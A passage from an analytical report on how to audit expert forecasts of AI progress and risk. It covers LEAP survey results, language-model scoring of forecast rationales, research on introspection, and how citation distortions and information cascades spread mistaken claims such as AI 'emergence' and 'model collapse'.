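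The domain experts expected more progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as special knowledge.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen. Still, an expert who expects a trend to break should have a reason, and an auditor can check whether the rationale includes one.

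Domain experts were less wrong about AI than superforecasters and gave higher estimates of the long-run danger, but this doesn't show that those higher estimates are right. The institute tested for a connection between accuracy and risk estimates across participants and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The accuracy scores also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, so the test can't rule out a connection specific to AI. Those 38 questions were only some of the tournament's 172, and the next batch resolves in 2030. One question in that batch is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

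### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's forecasts are newer, but events have already made some of them out of date. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

AI reached this point in 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*,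 reports that Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that computers can check. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

However, the LEAP question is still formally open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Besides the two-year wait, the Clay Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution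 would probably have been impossible without it. That should be the easiest requirement to meet for the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The mathematical community may take much longer to accept the proof than computers took to check it. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but defended the institute's "unhurried" evaluation and anticipated an arduous struggle for human understanding. The institute took seven years after publication to reach a decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium Prize problem solved before AI. The same wait would bring recognition for the Riemann hypothesis in late 2033 at the earliest. The question to which the median expert gave a 20.4% chance, whether the problem would be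 solved by 2030, could then resolve as "no" even though AI had done the mathematics four years before the deadline.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% came from the two-year rule, so we can't infer from it how good he expected AI to be at mathematics. Someone who saw only the number might call it badly out of date, even though his reasoning was sound.

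His 40% was about twice the median, largely because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland pointed out that forecasters who had never seen the remark would start with a very different estimate. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after Hassabis spoke, so the remark was useful even though a rival solved the problem first. But experts who saw it and gave it little weight were not necessarily careless, because heads of AI companies make many bold predictions and have an interest in making them.

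Other forecasters were also surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on Metaculus put the resolution of the hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the proof appeared, but warns that many users of the site don't keep their forecasts current. Some of the error may therefore have come from users who hadn't updated their forecasts after the Navier–Stokes result, which had been public for more than two months.

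### What one early success can show

The success in 2026 is consistent with the 60% forecast for 2040 and, if anything, favours it over the lower ones. If the question resolves as "yes", the squared error will be (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for a 60% forecast, 0.49 for a 30% forecast and 0.04 for an 81% forecast. But a single event can't establish which of these probabilities was right.

The date is more informative than the success itself. Suppose that in 2025 a reader thought there were two equally likely possibilities: the right probability of an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2026 was either 5% or 30%. After the solution, the probability that 30% was right becomes

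0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86.

Anyone who said 5% was probably too cautious, but there is still a one-in-seven chance that 5% was right and the early success was a fluke. The second solution in the same year adds less evidence than the first, because the same improvements in AI probably made both possible.

Even this calculation can't be done for the panel from LEAP's published numbers, because nobody asked the panel for the probability of a proof by the end of 2026. The median of 10% for 2027 can't be used instead, because the prize rules kept some of the forecasts low.

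People can also learn too much from one success. Mowshowitz quotes a report that a prediction market's probability of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low but that the jump was an overreaction. Revising forecasts about laboratory work by the same amount would be even less justified, because a novice growing human cells doesn't get the kind of feedback a computer can give by checking a proof.

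### How LEAP's panel revised its views

The panel had already become somewhat more impressed by AI before these results. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The question uses a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average forecasts of people who answered both times:

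| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

After the same nine months of news, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15% rose by more than one level, expecting considerably more of AI, and 11% fell by more than one level, expecting considerably less. Comparing the two groups' rationales would show whether they had read different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently.

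The same survey asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a median date of 2050. The institute's heading reports simply that the median forecast is for 2050. But half of 80% is only 40%, so the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% must be later, probably in the late 2050s. (As with any multiplication of medians, this is approximate.)

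Panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. An expert who predicted two hours on 5 May had failed to foresee that result, while one who gave the same answer on 10 May didn't know it had been published. An auditor therefore needs the date of each response, not just the dates of the survey.

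The median expert also gave even odds that the record would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028. At a seven-month doubling time, the record would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours by about February 2027, and at 3.6 months, by October 2026. Both groups therefore either expected a sharp slowdown or had not worked out what the trend implied.

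Sometimes the survey itself supplies the outdated information. In 2025, LEAP's organisers asked panellists what share of American working hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and told them that the latest figure was 2%. A newer version of the research behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, which Murphy and colleagues describe as roughly four times the current level, but it was nine times the figure the panellists saw. Nobody knows whether panellists shown the newer figure would still have forecast 18%, or would have kept the ninefold growth and forecast about 37%.

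## Does a well-reasoned rationale mean a more accurate judgement?

An expert can get the facts right and still reason badly from them. If good reasoning reliably went with accurate forecasts, readers could use a rationale to judge how much to trust the forecast, even when the outcome is decades away. Karvetski and colleagues tested this on a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question, leaving out any under ten words. This left 55,463 rationales averaging 60 words, compared with 92 for the LEAP experts.

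### Sixty markers of good and bad reasoning

An Explanation Quality Marker is a pattern of reasoning, defined in a few sentences of ordinary English, that a language model looks for in a rationale. Karvetski and colleagues wrote sixty, drawing on psychological research and on the training given to forecasters. For most of them, they predicted in advance whether the pattern would go with higher or lower accuracy:

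| Family | Expected to go with accuracy | Expected to go with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | (none) | Gut feeling, oversimplification, extreme confidence |
| Analytical reasoning | Base rates, analogies, several scenarios | (none) |
| Alignment and discipline | Forecast matches the text, attention to the time left | Forecast contradicts the text |
| Evidential sourcing | Citing news or data, assessing a source's credibility | (none) |
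| Integrative reasoning and framing | Verifiable facts, concrete detail | Vague generalities, abstract reasoning |
| Attitude and uncertainty | Openness to contrary evidence | Guessing, lamenting that the question is too complex |

OpenAI's GPT-4o read each question, forecast and rationale, and scored every marker 0 (no evidence of the pattern), 1 (partial or mixed evidence) or 2 (clear evidence). One forecaster, for example, was asked whether six-country talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December, the forecaster gave a 2% probability and wrote that time was running out and that Kim had not signalled willingness to discuss nuclear weapons.

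Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The talks did not resume, so this forecaster's 2% scored (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004, close to the perfect score of 0. But the question may have been easy, so the researchers compared each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts before it. If that median was 10%, it would have scored 0.01, and the forecaster would have beaten it by 0.0096. If the talks had resumed, the forecaster would have scored 0.9604 and the median 0.81, so the forecaster would have lost by 0.1504.

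To turn the markers into one number, they used LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors of little value. The composite score is

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅₀x₅₀,

where each x is a rationale's standardised score on one marker. (There are fifty because ten of the sixty markers appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales.) LASSO chooses the weights b that minimise the squared error in predicting accuracy plus a penalty, λ × (|b₁| + … + |b₅₀|), which pushes the weights of uninformative markers to exactly zero. For individual forecasts, 19 markers kept a weight. For their main results, Karvetski and colleagues fitted the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, and did this five times so that each fifth was tested once.

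The composite predicted accuracy better than earlier methods of text analysis did:

| Correlation with accuracy | Single forecasts (55,463) | Forecasters over a season (1,770) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Quality Markers | .19 | .51 |
| Earlier text analysis | .06 | .39 |

The earlier methods mostly counted words. One program sorts words into categories such as emotion and negation. Another looks for terms like "however" as a sign that the writer is weighing opposing views, though "however" can appear without a serious objection after it. The best single predictor of a forecaster's accuracy among these methods was a classifier that Karvetski and others built in 2022 to detect comparisons with similar past cases, with a correlation of .28.

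A correlation of .19 is weak. As a rough guide, of two forecasts picked at random, the one with the better composite would be more accurate about 56% of the time. For two forecasters judged over a season, the figure would be about 67%. The difference is largely due to luck, which affects any single outcome but averages out over many. The season figures include only people who wrote rationales on at least ten questions. LEAP's experts wrote about 15 each in the first three waves, so a similar average is possible for many of them, but a survey that collects one comment on one risk can offer only the weaker evidence of a single forecast.

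### What the markers detected

Forecasters whose rationales included verifiable facts, concrete detail or attention to the time left tended to be more accurate. Those whose rationales relied on gut feeling, oversimplified, expressed extreme confidence or cited evidence for only one side tended to be less accurate. Of the 36 markers that clearly correlated with forecasters' accuracy, 34 did so in the predicted direction. One exception was complaining that a question is too complex to forecast, which correlated with slightly better accuracy, perhaps because people who feel that way avoid extreme probabilities.

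The weight on any single marker is hard to interpret. For individual forecasts, extreme confidence had the largest negative weight, but calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had the second-largest positive weight. The two markers have nearly the same definition, since extreme confidence covers statements that an event "will" or "will not" happen. When two markers overlap this much, the weight on each depends on the other being included, so it would be a mistake to use the positive weight to advise forecasters to call more outcomes impossible.

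The scores also depend on which model is used and how it is prompted. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales and agreed moderately with GPT-4o (kappa = .59). Karvetski and colleagues then had GPT-4o score 500 rationales on one marker at a time instead of all sixty together, and only 60% of its scores stayed the same. When it scored contradiction between forecast and text separately, it marked 497 of the 500 as showing clear evidence of one, although in the joint scoring it had marked forecast and text as matching in nearly every rationale in the tournament. A composite score can still be useful if the model is consistent, but an auditor shouldn't tell an expert that their number contradicts their reasons just because a model scored it that way.

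One worry about the main result is that GPT-4o's training data included text written after the tournament, which may have revealed how the questions turned out. To check, Karvetski and colleagues fitted weights on the tournament data and applied them unchanged to 42,809 rationales from a later experiment, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's training data ended. The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 for forecasts and .46 for forecasters. This result is more impressive because participants in the later experiment gave ranges for quantities instead of probabilities.

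### Why weak rationales are easier to spot

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the tournament's forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. Average performance against the crowd improved from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third-lowest. It improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three.

This is partly because of how accuracy is scored. If the crowd says 10% and nothing happens, the best possible forecast, 0%, beats the crowd by only 0.01, while a forecast of 70% loses by 0.48. Bad forecasts therefore differ from ordinary ones far more than excellent forecasts do, which gives the markers more to detect. The faults of a bad rationale, such as relying on a hunch, are also likely to be visible in the text. Among rationales without such faults, accuracy probably depends more on whether the facts are right and how well the writer weighs them,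 which is hard to judge from the text alone.

The markers were also poor at picking the best forecasts from a crowd. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept the ten or twenty with the best-scoring rationales. This barely improved the median, which extreme forecasts hardly affect anyway. Selecting people by their average score over the season worked better. A survey organiser could use the markers to flag suspect rationales, but not to decide which of several competent experts to believe.

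Better-looking rationales don't guarantee better forecasts either. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned some newcomers to training in probability. The 214 trained newcomers used more statistical reasoning and more facts than the 199 untrained ones, but were almost exactly as accurate. The groups were too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, if surveys rewarded markers like these directly (LEAP already gives prizes for rationales), participants could learn to produce them without forecasting any better.

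### What human readers reward

In the tournament's final season, forecasters rated one another's rationales for usefulness, and 5,190 rationales received at least three ratings. The average rating correlated only .07 with forecast accuracy, compared with .23 for a composite fitted on the earlier seasons. This was partly because raters preferred long rationales, and length barely predicted accuracy. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, and they often disagreed with one another (average kappa of .24).

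The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human raters, who saw only the text, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. Raters can't tell that a forecast is too extreme for its reasons if they don't know the forecast. Karvetski and colleagues tested several prompts but never withheld the probability from the model, so we don't know how much of its advantage came from the text. In the later experiment, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did (.19 against .16), but were worse at predicting which forecasters were accurate (.33 against .46). The preference for longer rationales was nearly as strong in that experiment.

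Readers of AI risk surveys probably also prefer longer rationales. In LEAP, superforecasters wrote longer rationales than experts did, so readers may find the superforecasters more convincing because of length, which has little to do with accuracy.

### From geopolitics to AI catastrophe

The markers measure the form of an argument, so a rationale can earn full marks for verifiable facts without anyone having verified them, and a good score can't replace an audit of those facts. The Delphi panellist who cited Boeing's crashes as deaths caused by opaque AI gave a concrete, checkable example, which would score well on the markers, but the example was wrong. Karvetski and colleagues included a marker for assessing a source's credibility but had to drop it because so few forecasters did this. The researchers expected even uncritical use of a source to go with accuracy, reasoning that some evidence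 is better than none.

The weights also suit questions that resolved within weeks or months. For forecasters, attention to the time left had the second-largest positive weight, which makes sense when a treaty has eleven days to be signed but helps little with a forecast for 2100. Words such as "could" and "might", abstract reasoning, and analysing a case without looking at precedents all lower a rationale's score. An argument that AI might cause an unprecedented catastrophe can hardly avoid all of these, whereas the argument that no technology has ever wiped out humanity would gain credit for looking at the past. The two sides disagree partly about whether the past is a good guide to advanced AI, so using the tournament's weights would prejudge the dispute.

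Researchers could fit new weights to AI questions as they resolve, and LEAP will supply many of these questions. That would make the markers more useful for forecasts of benchmark scores or electricity use, but it would not show which kinds of reasoning work for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to fit. Until there is better evidence, it seems reasonable to drop the composite score and use a few of the warning signs, such as extreme confidence and one-sided evidence, as reasons to read a rationale more closely.

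### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may leave out reasoning that is hard to put into words, or write justifications after choosing a number. Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. Nisbett and Wilson concluded in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't report accurately what influenced their judgements. In their view, people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing their own thinking, and are right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

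In one of their experiments, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another experiment, which is closer to a survey of forecasts, students estimated how people had behaved on average in several psychology experiments. Some students first learned how one particular person had behaved. This information strongly influenced the estimates for some of the experiments and had no effect for others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree every time. LEAP's panellists may have been no better at judging how much the outdated 2% figure for AI-assisted work affected their forecasts.

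Nisbett and Wilson also describe a test of whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider could guess. Participants read about a job applicant, with experimenters varying five details, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then judged her and reported how each detail had influenced them. Their reports correlated at .94 with the actual effects for her intelligence, but at −.31 for how much they liked her, .14 for how sympathetic she seemed and .11 for how flexible. People who had never seen the application, and guessed how such details affect judgements, were just as accurate as the participants on all four judgements.

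These studies had weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid seeming foolish. A 1978 reply by Smith and Miller, summarised on PhilArchive, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and framed their argument so that no evidence could refute it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report reliably on information they were paying attention to at the time. On this account, people make errors when researchers ask about something they never paid attention to, such as the position of the stockings, because they have to guess.

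For a long time, little experimental work followed up the argument. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no experimental research programme continuing that work.

The strongest recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied in nine respects, then report how much weight they had given each one. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes, and .57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision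 scientists asked to predict the result for homes had expected only .44.

Morris and colleagues also showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for inferring the weights correctly, but the observers' average correlations were only about .63 for homes and .32 for films. People therefore seem to have had some knowledge of their own reasons that observers lacked. However, accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers had shown participants all the relevant features and told them from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

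In the lottery experiment reported in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, people's stated reasons nearly always fitted their choices. This doesn't show that the reasons led to the choices, because someone who chose on impulse and then made up a sensible explanation would also give a reason that fitted.

An expert's probability of catastrophe probably comes partly from conscious steps they can report, such as multiplying several probabilities together or deriving a low forecast from the rules of a prize. It probably also reflects influences they are less likely to notice, such as a number in the question or their colleagues' opinions. Many experts also formed their views years before the survey, and Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time. An expert asked why AI is dangerous may therefore repeat the field's standard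 arguments, whether or not those arguments persuaded them.

### Auditing reasons written after the number

If an expert chose 20% by instinct and then wrote a paragraph to justify it, an auditor can still check whether the claims in the paragraph are true, were up to date, and would justify 20%. These checks work whether the expert came up with the reasons before or after the number. The results also help readers, who may believe a false claim even if it didn't influence the expert's estimate.

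An auditor who finds a false claim in an expert's rationale can't conclude from it that the expert's estimate is too high. The expert may have had better reasons that they didn't write down, or no reasons at all. Two experts who wrote identical rationales could respond differently to the same correction, one by lowering the estimate and the other by looking for a new argument. If an audit found many false claims among worried experts, it would show that their published case was weak, but not that those mistakes caused their worry about AI.

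Auditors could give people who don't share an expert's view the question and the expert's number, and ask them to write the reasons they think the expert would give. If their versions closely match the expert's rationale, it is probably the standard case for that number, and auditors can learn little from it about how the expert reached the number. A specific calculation or unusual piece of evidence that no outsider guessed would be a better sign that the expert had used it.

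It is more reliable to show experts new evidence and see whether their estimate changes than to ask how it would change if a claim were false, since they may answer with another plausible theory about their own thinking. Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the result of their laboratory trial. But some forecasters who left their probability of an outbreak unchanged may have already expected that result, so a proper test would also record beforehand what each person expected the trial to show.

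## How does a mistaken claim spread among experts?

An expert who repeats a field's standard arguments can repeat its mistakes. Correlated error is error that experts share because they rely on the same source, assumption or method. Most research on how it arises comes from medicine, economics and philosophy, and little of it concerns AI.

### How citations turn a hypothesis into a fact

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle-wasting disease. Many researchers came to believe that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also appears in these patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this belief through every English-language paper in the PubMed database that made a statement about it. The 242 papers were linked by 675 citations, of which 636 supported the claim and 21 were critical.

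Very few of the papers contained relevant experimental data. Four reported data that supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four favourable papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the favourable ones, so the bias seems to have been against the results, not the people who reported them.

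Greenberg distinguishes several ways in which citations can mislead:

| Distortion | What authors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | The six critical papers received 6% of citations to the experimental data |
| Amplification | Cite reviews and other papers that contain no data on the claim | Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all chains of citations |
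| Citation diversion | Cite a paper for something it does not show | Three papers treated a study as confirmation, though it found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Cite a hypothesis as a fact | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the protein appears before other damage |
| Dead end citation | Cite a paper that says nothing on the point | Nine of the 37 citations about this order of events |

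The number of supporting citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while the number of chains of supporting citations grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The number of citations is a better measure of how often people repeated the claim, because counting chains exaggerates the spread. A single new paper that cites three reviews with 1,000 chains behind each adds about 3,000 chains.

Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found citation bias or invented facts in eight of them.

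Greenberg did no experiments on muscle, so the study shows that the claim had less support than it seemed to, not that it was false. An audit should follow each citation back to a paper with data, and then count the independent datasets instead of the papers that mention them.

### Following the people who went first

A group can also settle on a mistake even when no one misquotes anything. In an information cascade, people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have already decided. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch introduced the standard model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992).

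Suppose that experts announce in turn whether a claim is true, and that it is equally likely to be true or false. Each expert has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The process then works like this:

1. The first expert follows the evidence.
2. The next expert agrees if their own evidence points the same way. If it points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the expert tosses a coin.
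3. If these two verdicts agree, the third expert adopts them, whatever their own evidence suggests. If they disagree, the verdicts cancel out and the third expert is in the same position as the first.
4. An expert who adopts the others' verdict reveals nothing new, so everyone afterwards does the same.

The chances after two experts are:

| First two verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
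| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) | 0.595 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) | 0.195 |
| One of each | 0.7 × 0.3/2 + 0.3 × 0.7/2 | 0.210 |

To see why the third expert gives in, imagine that the first two said "true" but the third's evidence says "false". The probability that the claim is true is still

0.595 × 0.3 / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57.

When the first two experts disagree, the process restarts with the same odds. The share of cascades that end up wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. An expert working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the group does only slightly better than one member. If 21 experts with the same quality of evidence voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten experts is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

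A little more evidence can break a cascade because the cascade rests on so little. Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose private evidence was right 75% of the time. The chance that the 1,000th person was in a correct cascade was 81% if no evidence ever became public, 86% if an average of one piece did, and 98% if an average of ten did. When people can see one another's evidence as well as their verdicts, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes their behaviour. Surveys therefore have good reason to publish rationales along with probabilities, provided the rationales contain the experts' own evidence.

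In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman reviews laboratory tests of the model. He reports that groups mostly behave as it predicts, but individuals depart from it in both helpful and harmful ways. Some follow their own evidence against the crowd, which gives later people something to learn from. Others fail to realise that the later verdicts in a cascade carry almost no information. The model assumes that nobody's evidence is strong enough to overrule the crowd. If someone might have such evidence, the group eventually reaches the right answer.

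Real experts can argue, do experiments and change their minds, so a lasting mistake among them needs explaining. Greenberg thinks the amyloid belief may have been a cascade, and suggests why it lasted. Many authors probably never heard of the data against it, because no review article mentioned that data, and those who joined the consensus found it easier to publish and win grants.

### When a whole community hears the same bad luck

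Sharing evidence has a risk of its own, as Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, illustrates with four medical researchers. They are choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact better. Only C and D think the new one is more promising, so only they test it. Both get mildly discouraging results, of a kind that is 40% likely if the treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse. All four then revise their probability that it is better:

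| Researcher | Before | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

Nobody now believes in the new treatment, so nobody tests it again, and the mistake becomes permanent. The chance of two such results was 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, D would still have put the probability at 56% and kept testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers arranged in a ring, who each heard from only two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from one another, but they took much longer. Zollman wrote that this ordering held for any setting of the parameters.

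*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested a much wider range of settings and found that the ring's advantage usually disappeared. Zollman had made the treatments almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. For ten researchers doing 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and zero from 52.5% upwards. Larger groups gained little from the ring even at 50.1%. With 100 researchers, the fully connected group was right in 99.12% of simulations and the ring in 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

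Dense communication can therefore lock in a wrong belief, but mainly when data are scarce and the alternatives are hard to tell apart. Zollman now also says that the benefit of less communication depends on how hard the problem is. Even for hard problems, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have researchers keep testing unpopular options than hear less from one another.

These models don't fit the dispute over sudden jumps in AI ability very well. The mistake in Zollman's example lasts because everyone stops testing the alternative, but Schaeffer and colleagues published their tests of the scoring explanation less than a year after Wei and colleagues' paper appeared. Data on AI catastrophes are scarce, but no one learns about catastrophes by running repeated trials.

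Another simulation, in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026), modelled the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or takes up oxygen. Half of the simulated scientists observed how much gas a burning material absorbed, and the other half observed changes in mass, which favoured oxygen much more clearly. When the two groups shared only each theory's predictions, the gas observers still preferred phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

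The truth spread through confidence here because the better-informed group was confident in the right theory. Scientists in the model simply average their own support for a theory with that of their neighbours, so a confident but wrong group could presumably mislead the others in the same way. Like the gas observers, policy writers who can't assess machine-learning experiments have to rely partly on how confident the specialists seem.

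### The emergence claim in policy documents

The argument that scoring produces sudden jumps reached policy writers quickly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) warned in an appendix that performance on individual tasks may increase unexpectedly. It then mentioned the argument that such jumps are a "mirage" but said this did not "comprehensively" disprove the claim. That was a fair reading of Schaeffer and colleagues' limited conclusion.

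The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) followed a request by world leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park for a shared base of evidence. It cites four sources for "emergent" capabilities and warns that harmful ones may appear unexpectedly. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that some capabilities appear more gradually under continuous metrics. The four-to-one split may reflect the literature, since more papers had described jumps than had questioned them, and readers of the report do learn that the claim is disputed.

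Two documents from 2025 state the claim more strongly. One of them, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, describes specific capabilities as "highly unpredictable" and compares their arrival to water freezing. The comparison does not support the point about prediction, because water freezes at a well-known temperature. An abrupt change can still be easy to predict if one measures the right quantity.

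*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security. They rated emergence and the scaling of particular tasks as the most promising area. The survey's description of this area refers to "the phenomenon of emergence", in which abilities "arise unexpectedly with scaling", and cites Wei and colleagues. The specialists were rating the promise of the research, and someone who suspects that scoring causes the jumps in ability would also want more research on them. A hurried reader could still mistake the high rating for an endorsement of the description.

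Two full reports have followed the interim report, in January 2025 and February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) narrows its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Entirely gradual progress can produce such risks, so tracing the emergence claim by searching for the word would turn up many unrelated passages. It would be more useful to compare what each edition says about sudden abilities and check whether later editions keep the qualification about metrics.

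Researchers have also overstated the scoring explanation for sudden jumps. Zhao and colleagues appear to have misread the 92% figure for BIG-Bench, the kind of error Greenberg calls citation diversion. Their reading makes sudden jumps look more thoroughly debunked than they are.

Nobody seems to have built a citation network for the emergence claim, so its spread has to be inferred from a few documents. These can't show how many other documents leave out the contrary evidence, or whether any expert came to believe the claim by reading them. Experts hardly mention sudden jumps in the published excerpts from the Delphi study, which suggests that the claim may be less popular among experts than its place in policy documents implies.

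A proper study would require reading every passage that cites Wei and colleagues or Schaeffer and colleagues and recording which meaning of "emergence" the writer had in mind. It would also require checking when each passage was written, because Schaeffer and colleagues' rebuttal did not appear until April 2023, and Du and colleagues' reply to it did not appear until March 2024.

### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

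Experts can appear to agree because they use the same name for different things. "Model collapse" refers to the deterioration of AI models trained on the output of earlier models. As AI-generated text makes up more of the internet, this deterioration could become a reason to expect slower progress, and therefore less danger from very capable systems. The term is common enough that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a section on it among the risks of simulated data.

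In a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. Some researchers say a model collapses if its error increases at all. Others say the error must grow without limit over many generations of models, and others say collapse means that rare kinds of output disappear. A study can therefore find collapse under one definition but not another.

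Whether collapse occurs also depends on what developers do with their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed this in 2024 for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each generation learns only from the output of the one before, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If each generation learns from the original data and all the output so far, the error is

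1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

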